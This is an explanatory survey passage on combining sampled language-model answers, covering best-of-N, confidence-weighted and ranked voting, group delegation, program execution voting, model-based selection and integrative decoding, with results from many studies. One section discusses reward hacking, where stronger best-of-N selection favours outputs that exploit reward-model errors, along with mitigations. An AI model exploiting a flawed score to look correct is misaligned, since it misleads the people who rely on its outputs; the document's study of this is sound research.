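A majority vote counts a careful chain of reasoning and a careless one equally. An aggregator can instead score the samples and return the best one, or give some votes more weight. A good scorer can select a correct answer that few samples give. Weighting votes by a model's confidence in its own samples has usually added at most a point or two of accuracy, and one large study found no reliable gain.

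### What best-of-N can gain

Best-of-N needs only one correct sample, as long as that sample gets the highest score. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed pass@N, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N when each sample is independently correct with probability p.

To see how strongly best-of-N selects, give each text a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that a random sample scores lower. If no two texts have the same score, the position of a random sample is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of N samples has a position below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its average position is therefore

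∫₀¹ (1 − u^N) du = N/(N + 1)

This is 0.5 for one sample, 0.80 for four, 0.94 for 16 and 0.985 for 64. Most of the gain in score comes early.

The same argument shows how far best-of-N moves from the model's own distribution. The position of the winner has density N u^(N−1), compared with a density of 1 for an ordinary sample, and the KL divergence between the two is

log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound. The true divergence can be much smaller when the model has few texts to choose from. If it can write only two texts, each with probability 0.5, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any N. In two examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the true divergence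 levelled off as N grew, while the formula's value kept rising.

Best-of-N can return a text only if it appears among the N samples, so the chance of returning a text with probability p is at most Np. With a small N, even a bad scorer can't make a very rare output common.

### When more samples make it worse

A larger N also gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 30% of samples are correct and score 0.8, 69% are wrong and score 0.3, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95. Best-of-N is right when at least one sample is correct and no sample scores 0.95. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

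| N | Pass@N | Best-of-N is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 8 | 94% | 87% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 85% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 53% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 8% |

The average score rises throughout. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or over-optimisation, because the selection favours outputs that exploit errors in the score.

In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K also rose and then fell as N grew. The paper's alternative lowers uncertain estimates, following the principle of pessimism from reinforcement learning. This method's accuracy kept improving with N. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the same warning about flawed reward models.

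True quality doesn't have to fall as selection becomes stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible patterns: quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If it rises and then falls, there is a best N, which a user can look for on questions with known answers.

Whether accuracy keeps rising or falls as more samples are drawn depends largely on the highest scores. If wrong samples have more variable scores than correct ones, the highest scores may eventually come from wrong samples, even when correct samples score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to work out when each outcome occurs. On datasets where reward hacking occurred, the paper's method beat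 ordinary best-of-N with less computation.

Best-of-N has no general advantage over voting when the scorer is an ordinary reward model. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) compared the two on ten models and six benchmarks, using eight samples per question and a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B as the scorer. Best-of-N had the higher average accuracy on five models, and majority voting had it on the other five.

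Best-of-N's results depended on the kind of question. It won with seven of the ten models on algebra problems from AQuA, but lost with nine on WikiData, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. A plausible reason is that a reward model can spot mistakes in an algebra solution but can't check a fact it hasn't learned.

### The model's own probability as the score

Best-of-N can work without a reward model by scoring each sample with the probability the language model gave it, a method called *sample-and-rank*. Wang and colleagues compared it with self-consistency on code-davinci-001, the weaker of their two GPT-3 models, using the same number of samples for both. Sample-and-rank improved with more samples, but gained much less than self-consistency's majority vote.

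With enough samples, sample-and-rank returns the model's most probable text. In the X, Y, Z example, that text ends in Y, whereas a vote on answers returns Z.

Ranking by probability also favours short chains, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a chain of 50 tokens is about 190 times as probable as a chain of 100.

### Weighting each vote

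A *weighted vote* combines scores with counting. It gives each sample i a weight wᵢ and outputs the answer a that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]. If all weights are equal, this is a plain majority vote.

With unlimited samples, the total weight for each answer is proportional to its probability times the average weight of the samples that give it. If a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the correct one has 0.3, weighting selects the correct answer only if its samples have more than twice the average weight of the wrong answer's samples. Small differences in weight can therefore change the result only when the vote is close.

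Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022 with PaLM-540B, weighting each sample by its probability. They used two versions of the weight. The unnormalised weight is the product of the token probabilities. The normalised weight adjusts for length by taking their geometric mean:

exp((1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ))

where K is the number of tokens and P(tₖ) is the probability of token k given the text before it. For each version they also tried dividing an answer's total weight by its number of votes, which gives a weighted average instead of a sum.

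| Aggregator | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% | 94.7% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Plain count | 74.4% | 99.3% | 86.6% | 80.7% |
| Sum of normalised weights | 74.1% | 99.3% | 86.8% | 80.7% |
| Sum of unnormalised weights | 59.9% | 92.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Average of unnormalised weights | 56.3% | 90.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Average of normalised weights | 22.1% | 59.7% | 40.5% | 52.1% |

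Normalised weights gave almost the same results as a plain count because the weights were almost equal. For example, two chains of 100 tokens with average log-probabilities per token of −0.10 and −0.14 have normalised weights of 0.90 and 0.87, so each counts as about one vote.

The unnormalised weights of the same chains are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻¹⁴, so the first counts as much as 55 copies of the second. One sample can then decide the whole vote, as in sample-and-rank. Power sampling makes voting worse for the same reason.

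Averaging the weights ignores how many chains gave each answer. With normalised weights, every answer in this example averages about 0.9, so an answer from one slightly more confident chain beats one that thirty other chains agree on. This explains why the method scored only 22.1% on GSM8K, far below greedy decoding.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Wang and colleagues concluded from the nearly equal weights that the model couldn't distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, argue that the small differences are informative but need enlarging. Their method, *confidence-informed self-consistency*, has three steps after sampling:

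1. Get a confidence score cᵢ for each sample from the model.
2. Turn the scores into weights proportional to exp(cᵢ/τ), where τ is a constant tuned on questions with known answers.
3. Take a weighted vote.

The constant τ plays the same role as β in the reward-weighted method of Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues. A large value gives a plain vote, and a value near 0 gives best-of-N.

On the bike question, suppose three samples answer 40 with confidence 0.90 and two answer 25 with confidence 0.95. If the scores are used directly as weights, 40 wins 2.70 to 1.90. At τ = 0.05, the extra 0.05 of confidence multiplies a sample's weight by e ≈ 2.7, so 25 wins 5.4 to 3.

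Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four scores on nine open-weight models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, and four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The first score was the normalised probability of the sample. For the other three, they showed the model its own solution and asked it to rate its confidence. Two of these scores are the rating itself, either 0 or 1 or a number from 0 to 100. The fourth score, P(True), uses the 0-or-1 question but takes the probability the model gives to the token "1". A rating takes about 20 extra input tokens and one output token, while a solution takes hundreds of tokens.

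The table gives averages with ten samples. Samples saved is the reduction from the number that a plain vote needs for the same accuracy.

| Score | Samples saved | Relative gain in accuracy | Calibration error | Correct sample scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 30% | 0.4% | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Normalised probability | 31% | 0.8% | 0.090 | 59.0% |
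| P(True) | 46% | 1.1% | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The large savings in samples and the small gains in accuracy describe the same result. Accuracy rises slowly after the first few votes, so a plain vote needs many more samples to gain another point. A relative gain of 1.1% would raise a model from 70% to about 70.8%. P(True) needed an average of ten samples where plain voting needed 18.6, but if both used ten samples, their accuracy would differ little.

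The last two columns help explain which scores work. *Calibration error* is the gap between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The 0-or-1 rating had the smallest error but was the least useful for voting. This can happen when confidence depends only on the question. If a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and always gives those rates as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But every sample of the same question gets the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the vote. To be useful for voting, scores must separate correct from wrong samples of the same question. The last column measures this as the share of pairs, one correct and one wrong sample of the same question, in which the correct sample scored higher.

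Enlarging the differences mattered too. Without the second step, P(True) saved 32% of samples instead of 46%.

Other studies have reported gains from weighting. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a vote over 16 samples from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks did better when each sample was weighted by its stated confidence, and stating confidence as a score from 0 to 10 worked better than using three verbal levels. The study presents this as an illustration and advises testing the weights on the target task before using them. *VecCISC* (2026) gets its scores from a separate critic model, and it groups the reasoning chains and scores only representative ones to save computation.

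A *verifier*, trained to recognise correct solutions, can supply better weights than the model's own confidence. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested one on MATH500 with a version of Qwen-2.5-7B compressed to 4 bits. With two samples at T = 0.7, the weighted vote scored 72.7%, against 70.0% for a plain vote and 71.0% for greedy decoding. Two votes can only agree or tie, so the whole gain over the plain vote came from breaking ties. The weighted vote stayed ahead at every sample count tested, up to eight.

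### Letting each sample rank several answers

A sample can also say more than one thing about the answer. Wang, Wang and Huang asked models to end each chain with a ranking, such as "C > B > A > D", and counted the rankings with three rules:

- *Instant-runoff voting* counts first choices. If no answer has more than half, it removes the one with the fewest and passes those votes to each ballot's next choice, then repeats.
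- *Borda count* gives an answer more points the higher it ranks. With three answers, first place is worth 3 points, second 2 and third 1.
- *Mean reciprocal rank* gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and averages the points.

The rules can disagree. In the paper's example for instant-runoff voting, three samples rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and three rank c > a > b.

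| Answer | First choices | After removing b | Borda count | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 17 | 0.65 |
| b | 2 | removed | 15 | 0.56 |
| c | 3 | 5 | 16 | 0.63 |

A plain count gives a tie, instant runoff returns c, and the other two rules return a. No answer is the obvious winner, because a beats b on six of the eight ballots, b beats c on five, and c beats a on five.

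Ranked voting had the highest average accuracy with each of the ten models. The table shows the averages over the six benchmarks for four of those models. Every method except the first used eight samples at T = 0.7.

| Model | One response | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.7% | 68.5% | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
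| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.4% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.8% | 86.4% | 86.9% | 87.3% |

The gain nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model. Rankings help partly by breaking some ties. On CommonsenseQA with LLaMA-3-8B, 5.1% of plain votes ended in a tie, compared with 2.3% to 4.4% under the ranked rules.

Asking for a ranking also changes the prompt, so the comparison measures the effects of both the prompt and the aggregator. Wang, Wang and Huang varied the number of ranked answers from one to five. With one answer per sample, all three rules reduce to a plain vote, yet on WikiData the ranking prompt already scored higher than the original one, so part of the gain there must come from the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, the ranked methods beat the plain vote only with two or more answers per sample, which suggests that the lower-ranked answers carried useful information.

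### 280 combinations and no clear win

Althoubi tested weighted votes more broadly, on the eight models and modes and five benchmarks used to measure how reasoning concentrates errors. The study picked one confidence signal from each of six families:

- a probe or self-check of the finished sample
- token entropy
- log-probability
- the length of the chain
- agreement with the other samples
- hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait"

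Each of the six signals served as a vote weight, and a seventh method combined them with coefficients fitted on MATH-500. Seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks make 280 combinations.

No weighted vote or score beat the plain count after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five combinations reached the 5% significance level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance if the tests were exact.

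Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of the 65,576 cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Some of the overlap is automatic because one of the weighting signals is agreement, the share of votes an answer received. If an answer has c of eight votes and each counts c/8, its total is c²/8, which is largest for the answer with the most votes.

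These figures show that any gain was small, but they don't rule one out. The weighted and plain votes differed on an average of about eight questions per combination on MATH-500 and about one on AIME. The correction requires the smallest of the 280 p-values to be below 0.00018, but a weighted vote that won all of 13 disputed questions would have a p-value of 0.00024 in a two-sided sign test. Hardly any combination had enough disputed questions to pass. Over all the combinations, the weighted vote won about 569 of the 1,010 disputed cases, a gain of about 0.2 percentage points if the plain vote was right in all the others. The 1,010 cases aren't independent, because the seven methods reuse the same samples.

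Althoubi also found that, in the fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, a high log-probability on the answer token counted in a sample's favour with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. The model's weights were the same in both modes. The reason may be that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, as Bahuguna's results also suggested. A vote weighted by this signal would then favour wrong answers to which the model gave a higher probability.

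The study covers weighting only. A method that discards the least confident samples before a plain vote could give different results.

### Passing votes to similar groups

Yasushi Sakai, Allen Song and Kent Larson report a clearer gain in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*. Their method borrows from liquid democracy, a voting system in which people can pass their votes to others they trust. It treats groups of samples as voters and works as follows for each question:

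1. Draw 128 samples and divide them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most frequent answer.
2. Compute each group's confidence α, which is 1 minus the entropy of its eight answers. The entropy is scaled by log 8 and includes a small correction for the group's size. If the answers split 6, 1 and 1, α is about 0.59. If they all agree, it is 1.
3. Use a second neural network to turn the reasoning of each sample into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Subtract the average vector for the question, so that only the differences between the samples remain, and average the results within each group.
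4. Let each group keep a share α of its vote for its own answer. Divide the rest among the other groups in proportion to the similarity of their vectors, with nothing for groups whose similarity is negative.
5. Each group treats the votes it receives in the same way, keeping a share α and passing on the rest. Repeat until every vote has reached an answer, and return the answer with the most.

The subtraction in step 3 is essential. Without it, all the groups had similarities between 0.88 and 0.99 because their reasoning concerned the same question. They then divided their votes almost evenly, and the gain over majority voting disappeared.

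In one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong answer D and six chose the correct answer I. The D groups kept an average of 29% of their votes and the I groups 33%, so D led on the votes kept at the first step. But the D groups had reached their answer by unrelated reasoning, while the I groups had reasoned similarly. The D groups therefore passed 53% of their remaining votes to the I groups, although these were only six of the 15 other groups. The final count was 8.94 for I and 7.06 for D.

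A short calculation shows when this happens. Suppose k groups choose A and m choose B, with n = k + m. A group that keeps a share α passes on r = (1 − α)/α votes for every vote it keeps. Let λ be the share of the passed votes that goes to the other side. The final total for A is its original k votes, minus what its groups send across, plus what they receive:

M_A = k − r_A λ_A M_A + r_B λ_B M_B

Since M_A + M_B = n, the two sides tie at n/2 each. B overtakes A when

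n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m

In the philosophy question, the left side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481) = 5.4, more than the margin of 4. The formula treats all groups on one side as identical, but it predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions whose winner was one of the top two answers.

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. On one engineering question, seven groups chose the correct answer and seven chose the wrong one. The groups that chose the wrong answer were more consistent, so they kept more of their votes and the wrong answer won.

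On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a majority vote over the 16 groups scored 40.71% and delegation scored 42.21%. At least one group had the correct answer on 44.68% of questions, so no method that picks one of the groups' answers could score higher than that. On the 8,099 questions where no answer had 12 or more of the 16 votes, delegation was right and the majority wrong 366 times, while the reverse happened 185 times, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

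The gain is harder to interpret because the baseline counts the 16 group answers instead of the 128 samples, which discards how the samples split within each group. Suppose two groups each give D four times, I three times and a third answer once, while another group gives I eight times. The group vote is 2 to 1 for D, but a count of the samples is 14 to 8 for I. Weighting groups by their consistency may partly recover that lost information.

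The baseline also counts ties as wrong, so any method that breaks some ties correctly gains. One version of delegation used the variety of a group's reasoning in place of its confidence. That value was close to 0.5 for every group in the philosophy question, yet over the whole benchmark this version gained 1.2 points and won 187 of its 226 disagreements with the majority. Breaking ties would explain this. A plain count of all 128 samples with random tie-breaking would be a fairer comparison.

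### Why the studies disagree

The two 2026 studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Althoubi | *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 8 | 128, in 16 groups |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Model size | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 1.7 billion |
| Questions | 1,171 from five benchmarks | 12,032 from MMLU-Pro |
| Baseline | count of samples | count of groups, with ties wrong |
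| Result | no significant gain in 280 combinations | gain of 1.5 points |

The number of test questions may explain much of the disagreement. Althoubi used 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, so a gain of 1.5 points is only four or five more correct answers, which a single test can't distinguish from chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who also found small gains, used about 17,000 questions.

Weighting had more room to help some models than others. A single sample from Althoubi's models was right on 70% to 87% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so the correct answer usually won a plain count. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, sampled at a very high temperature, often produced no dominant answer, so a small change in weight could decide the vote.

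Althoubi mostly weighted each sample by a property of that sample, whereas delegation measures the consistency of a group of eight and compares the reasoning of different groups. Eight samples in total are too few to form several such groups. Relying on similar reasoning is also risky for models whose errors are concentrated, because samples that make the same mistake may reason alike, and delegation would then give the mistake more weight.

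The same score can work well in one study and poorly in another. P(True) was the best of Taubenfeld and colleagues' four scores, but Sakai, Song and Larson found it slightly worse than chance at separating correct from wrong answers. The quarter of groups with the highest values was right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups. They attribute this to their small model and high temperature. Their measure also pools all questions, whereas a weighted vote compares samples of the same question. Papers also define scores and voting rules slightly differently, so *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) documents each one it uses. Someone choosing a weight for a new model can draw several samples for each of a few hundred questions with known answers, then check how often correct samples score higher than wrong samples of the same question.

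## How can free-form answers be combined?

Majority voting counts exact matches, so when five sampled essays, proofs or programs all differ, it does no better than a single sample. An aggregator for free-form answers can instead treat answers as equal when they have the same meaning or, for programs, the same behavior. It can also ask a model to choose among the answers or to write a new one based on them.

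### Running the programs

Two programs with almost no lines in common can still compute the same thing, and a computer can check this by running them. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes a vote based on this check. The aggregator discards programs with syntax errors, runs the rest on the same inputs, groups those whose outputs match, and returns one program from the largest group.

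Suppose five samples each try to return the second-largest number in a list.

| Program | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Output for [5, 5, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, take the second from the top | 2 | 5 |
| Keep the two largest entries, return the smaller | 2 | 5 |
| Remove duplicates, then sort | 2 | 4 |
| Find the maximum, then the largest number below it | 2 | 4 |
| Delete every copy of the maximum, take the new maximum | 2 | 4 |

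All five programs agree on [3, 1, 2], so a vote on that input alone can't separate them. On [5, 5, 4], the vote is 3 to 2 for the programs that ignore the repeated 5. The result depends on the inputs as well as the programs. If the task supplies too few inputs, a model can write more. Yang and colleagues cite CodeT in their paper on power sampling as a method that evaluates generated programs and generated tests together by running them.

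### Comparing the wording

Nobody can run an essay, but a program can measure how much two essays overlap. MBR decoding with a similarity measure does this by comparing each text with all the others. Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, first look for the largest group of similar texts and then compare texts only within it:

1. For each pair of texts, compute the shared words as a fraction of all the distinct words in either text. Do the same for two-word and three-word sequences, and add the three fractions.
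2. Split the texts into two groups so that little similarity crosses the divide. The split comes from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the similarities.
3. Compute the *conductance* of the split. This is the total similarity between the groups, divided by the total similarity of one group's texts to all the other texts, using whichever group has the smaller total.
4. If the conductance is below 0.8, keep the larger group and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and return the text with the highest total similarity to the rest of its group.

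In the email example, two samples said "The meeting is cancelled" and three said in different words that it had moved to Friday. The two copies have a similarity of 3, and any two of the Friday sentences have a similarity of 1.29. A cancelled sentence and a Friday sentence have a similarity of 0.39, or 0.96 if the Friday sentence is "The meeting is moved to Friday". Separating the two groups gives a conductance of 0.37, so ModeX keeps the Friday group. Separating one Friday sentence from the other two would give a conductance of 1, so the splitting stops. The three sentences then tie, and the shared word "is", which decided the result under plain similarity scoring, no longer affects the choice.

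The method still compares words, not meanings. "The meeting is moved to Monday" has a similarity of 1.98 to the same sentence with "Friday", so it would be closer to that sentence than paraphrases that give the right day would be. Choi and Li acknowledge that word overlap can also miss valid paraphrases.

With 16 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ModeX solved 75.6% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 69.9% for an average single sample. A faster version, which drops unrepresentative samples every 100 tokens during generation, reached 78.7%. On mathematics, ModeX scored 78.0%, the same as choosing the sample with the lowest perplexity, a measure based on the model's own token probabilities. A single sample scored 71.0%, and best-of-16 with a reward model scored 82.0%. Choi and Li didn't compare ModeX with a majority vote on the mathematics answers, so the results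 don't show how much using the samples' wording improves on counting their final answers.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, train the measure of similarity instead. They add six special tokens to the end of each finished sample and average the vectors that the language model computes for them. During training, samples with the same answer get vectors that point in similar directions, and samples with different answers get vectors that point apart. Only the six tokens change, so the language model itself stays the same. Sample i then gets the score

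(1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ / 0.5)

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of samples i and j, and the sum covers the other N − 1 samples. The exponential makes close neighbours count most. A similarity of 0.9 adds 6.0 to the sum, while a similarity of 0.1 adds 1.2.

Oh and Lee tested this method with ten samples on six benchmarks whose answers are short enough for an exact vote. It averaged 72.3% against 72.2% for majority voting with Llama-3.1-8B, 76.8% against 77.1% with Qwen3-8B, and 82.6% against 82.7% with Llama-3.3-70B. These results are a tie, although the abstract presents the method as surpassing majority voting. The method is still useful because it also works where no exact vote is possible, and it adds at most 0.9% to the running time. On HumanEval, it raised Llama-3.1-8B from 54.5% to 57.9% but left Llama-3.3-70B at 82.3%.

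### Asking a model to choose

Chen and colleagues introduced *universal self-consistency*, in which the program draws eight samples, puts them all into one prompt, and returns the one that the model picks as most consistent with the others. In one example, the question asks for a list of names and no two samples give the same list. The model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

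The table shows Chen and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 Turbo. BIRD-SQL tests models on writing database queries, and ARCADE tests them on writing Python code for data analysis. The vote is based on final answers in mathematics and execution results in programming.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | BIRD-SQL | ARCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.4% | 33.2% | 42.4% | 26.0% |
| One sample at random | 68.5% | 26.3% | 41.9% | 26.8% |
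| Majority vote | 78.5% | 38.0% | 45.6% | 29.8% |
| Universal self-consistency | 77.8% | 38.1% | 45.5% | 30.1% |

The model's choice scored within 0.7 points of the vote on all four benchmarks, without parsing answers or running code. It also helped where voting is impossible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception, the share of truthful answers from Google's PaLM 2-L rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% with the model's choice.

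The instruction can also change the aggregator's criterion for choosing a sample. For summaries of government reports, telling it to pick the most consistent sample raised ROUGE-1 from 38.8 with greedy decoding to 40.2, and telling it to pick the most detailed one raised the score to 42.4. Part of that gain may come from length, since a longer summary has more chances to share words with a reference of about 500 words.

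Chen and colleagues shuffled the samples into five random orders, and accuracy barely changed. The number of samples mattered more. Increasing it from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which they attribute to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting.

Small models are bad at judging candidate answers. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew five samples per question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks. A single sample was right 45.5% of the time on average, and a majority vote 49.7%. Universal self-consistency did worse than a single sample, scoring 43.8% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 28.7% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Programs may be harder to judge than arithmetic. In the examples in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the judging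 model worked through the candidate answers to a GSM8K problem step by step, but with candidate programs it went straight to a conclusion.

*Generative selection* asks a reasoning model to pick the best candidate rather than the most typical one, so a correct answer can be chosen even if only one candidate gives it. The prompt lists numbered solutions and tells the model to analyse them and end with the number of the best one. The original version, *GenSelect* (2025), shows the model summaries of the solutions because showing the full reasoning had no significant benefit in early experiments.

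Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick a correct solution from several candidates. Each training prompt held 2 to 16 solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct, and the model was rewarded for picking a correct one. They tested it on competition mathematics problems and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with eight solutions per problem from a model of the same size without this training.

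| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Selector, untrained | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Selector, trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Selector, trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Untrained 8-billion-parameter selector | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
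| Pass@8 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

On mathematics, training brought the small selector close to the performance of one nearly five times its size. It beats the majority vote by less than two percentage points on the two AIME contests, which is less than one problem in a contest of 30, and by much more on HMMT, a university-run tournament. The paper reports no majority vote for code, although one could have been taken over the programs' outputs, so it doesn't show whether a trained selector beats execution-based voting.

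### Writing a new answer

A model can also read all the samples and write a new answer. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this generative self-aggregation in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*. Their program draws three samples, lists them under the question as reference solutions, and prompts the model to review them and solve the problem, without having it pick the best sample. They argue that ordinary training teaches models to continue text but gives them little practice in judging it.

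Each method compared calls the model four times, so the vote uses four samples. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers a method's output to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MBPP | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Greedy decoding | 82.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% | 55.2% | 27.6% |
| | Majority vote | 86.4% | 31.7% | 33.3% | – | – |
| | Model chooses one | 85.0% | 31.3% | 33.3% | 53.2% | 29.1% |
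| | Model writes a new answer | 86.1% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Greedy decoding | 93.5% | 76.5% | 41.1% | 73.2% | 48.0% |
| | Majority vote | 94.8% | 77.3% | 40.4% | – | – |
| | Model chooses one | 94.5% | 76.8% | 38.4% | 72.6% | 50.2% |
| | Model writes a new answer | 94.7% | 78.3% | 42.2% | 74.2% | 55.9% |

Writing a new answer beat choosing one of the sampled answers in all ten comparisons. It scored one to two points higher than majority voting on MATH and GPQA and slightly lower on GSM8K. Its clearest gain over greedy decoding was with GPT-4o mini on AlpacaEval, where majority voting is not possible. On the MBPP programming problems, it added one point or nothing.

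AggLM, the trained aggregator in *The Majority is not always right*, learned to do this by reinforcement learning. It was given eight solutions per problem and received a reward of 1 if its own final answer was correct. Its score on AIME 2024 depended heavily on the mix of training problems. Training only on problems where the most frequent answer was wrong gave 64.2%, hardly above the 63.6% of an untrained aggregator. Adding every problem where the most frequent answer was correct raised the score to 66.2%, while adding just one of these for every two of the first kind raised it to 70.7%.

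| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote over eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Trained aggregator | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Pass@8 | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The gain over voting came mainly from problems where even the most frequent answer had few votes. Where most samples agreed, the two methods did about equally well. The aggregator also takes little compute to run, generating about 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, while each solution took over 10,000. On three of the four contests, it did better with eight solutions than voting did with sixteen.

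### Voting on every token

Putting all the samples into one prompt makes the prompt longer with every sample. *Integrative decoding*, from Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, avoids this by building a separate input for each sample. An input contains the question, one sample, and the question again with an instruction to answer it once more. The model processes all the inputs at the same time, and at each step the program picks the single token v that maximises

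Σⱼ log p(v | question, sample j, question, text so far)

The method appends the chosen token to every input, so each input continues with the same answer. The order of the samples doesn't affect the result, because the sum is the same in any order.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with short biographies of Harry Potter. Suppose the new text has reached "Born on", two inputs contain samples with a July birthday, and a third contains a sample with a May birthday. If the three inputs give July probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and May 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, July wins. This is because summing logarithms ranks tokens by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.128 for July and 0.007 for May.

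Because the rule multiplies probabilities, a single input can also come close to vetoing a token, so the rule isn't a majority vote on tokens. Suppose the probabilities for July are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001, and for May 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. July is more likely under two of the three inputs, but May wins by 0.009 to 0.00036 because the third nearly rules July out.

Integrative decoding beat both greedy decoding and universal self-consistency on TruthfulQA for all six models that Cheng and colleagues tested, with answers scored by truthfulness times informativeness. The gains over greedy decoding ranged from 3.7 to 11.2 points. On LongFact, which asks for long descriptions and scores the individual facts in them, the gains over greedy decoding ranged from 1.6 to 8.5 points. GPT-4 judged the answers.

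The same experiments show that combining samples can lose information. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) proposes Fine-Grained Self-Consistency, which extracts the segments on which samples agree and generates an output from them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on LongFact with Llama 3, the method raised the share of stated facts that were true from 90.0% to 92.5%. But recall, which rises with the number of true facts stated, fell from 70.7% to 47.3%. A fact that only one sample mentions may still be true, but aggregation based on consensus tends to drop it.

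### Can an aggregator fix samples that are all wrong?

A vote or a selector fails when every sample is wrong, but a model that writes its own answer can still be right. In one example from *The Majority is not always right*, all eight sampled solutions to a geometry problem were wrong. AggLM calculated an area of 507√3 and the correct answer, 510. Its output then compared this with the other solutions, which gave 15, 28 and 508, and raised the possibility of switching to 508, but kept 510.

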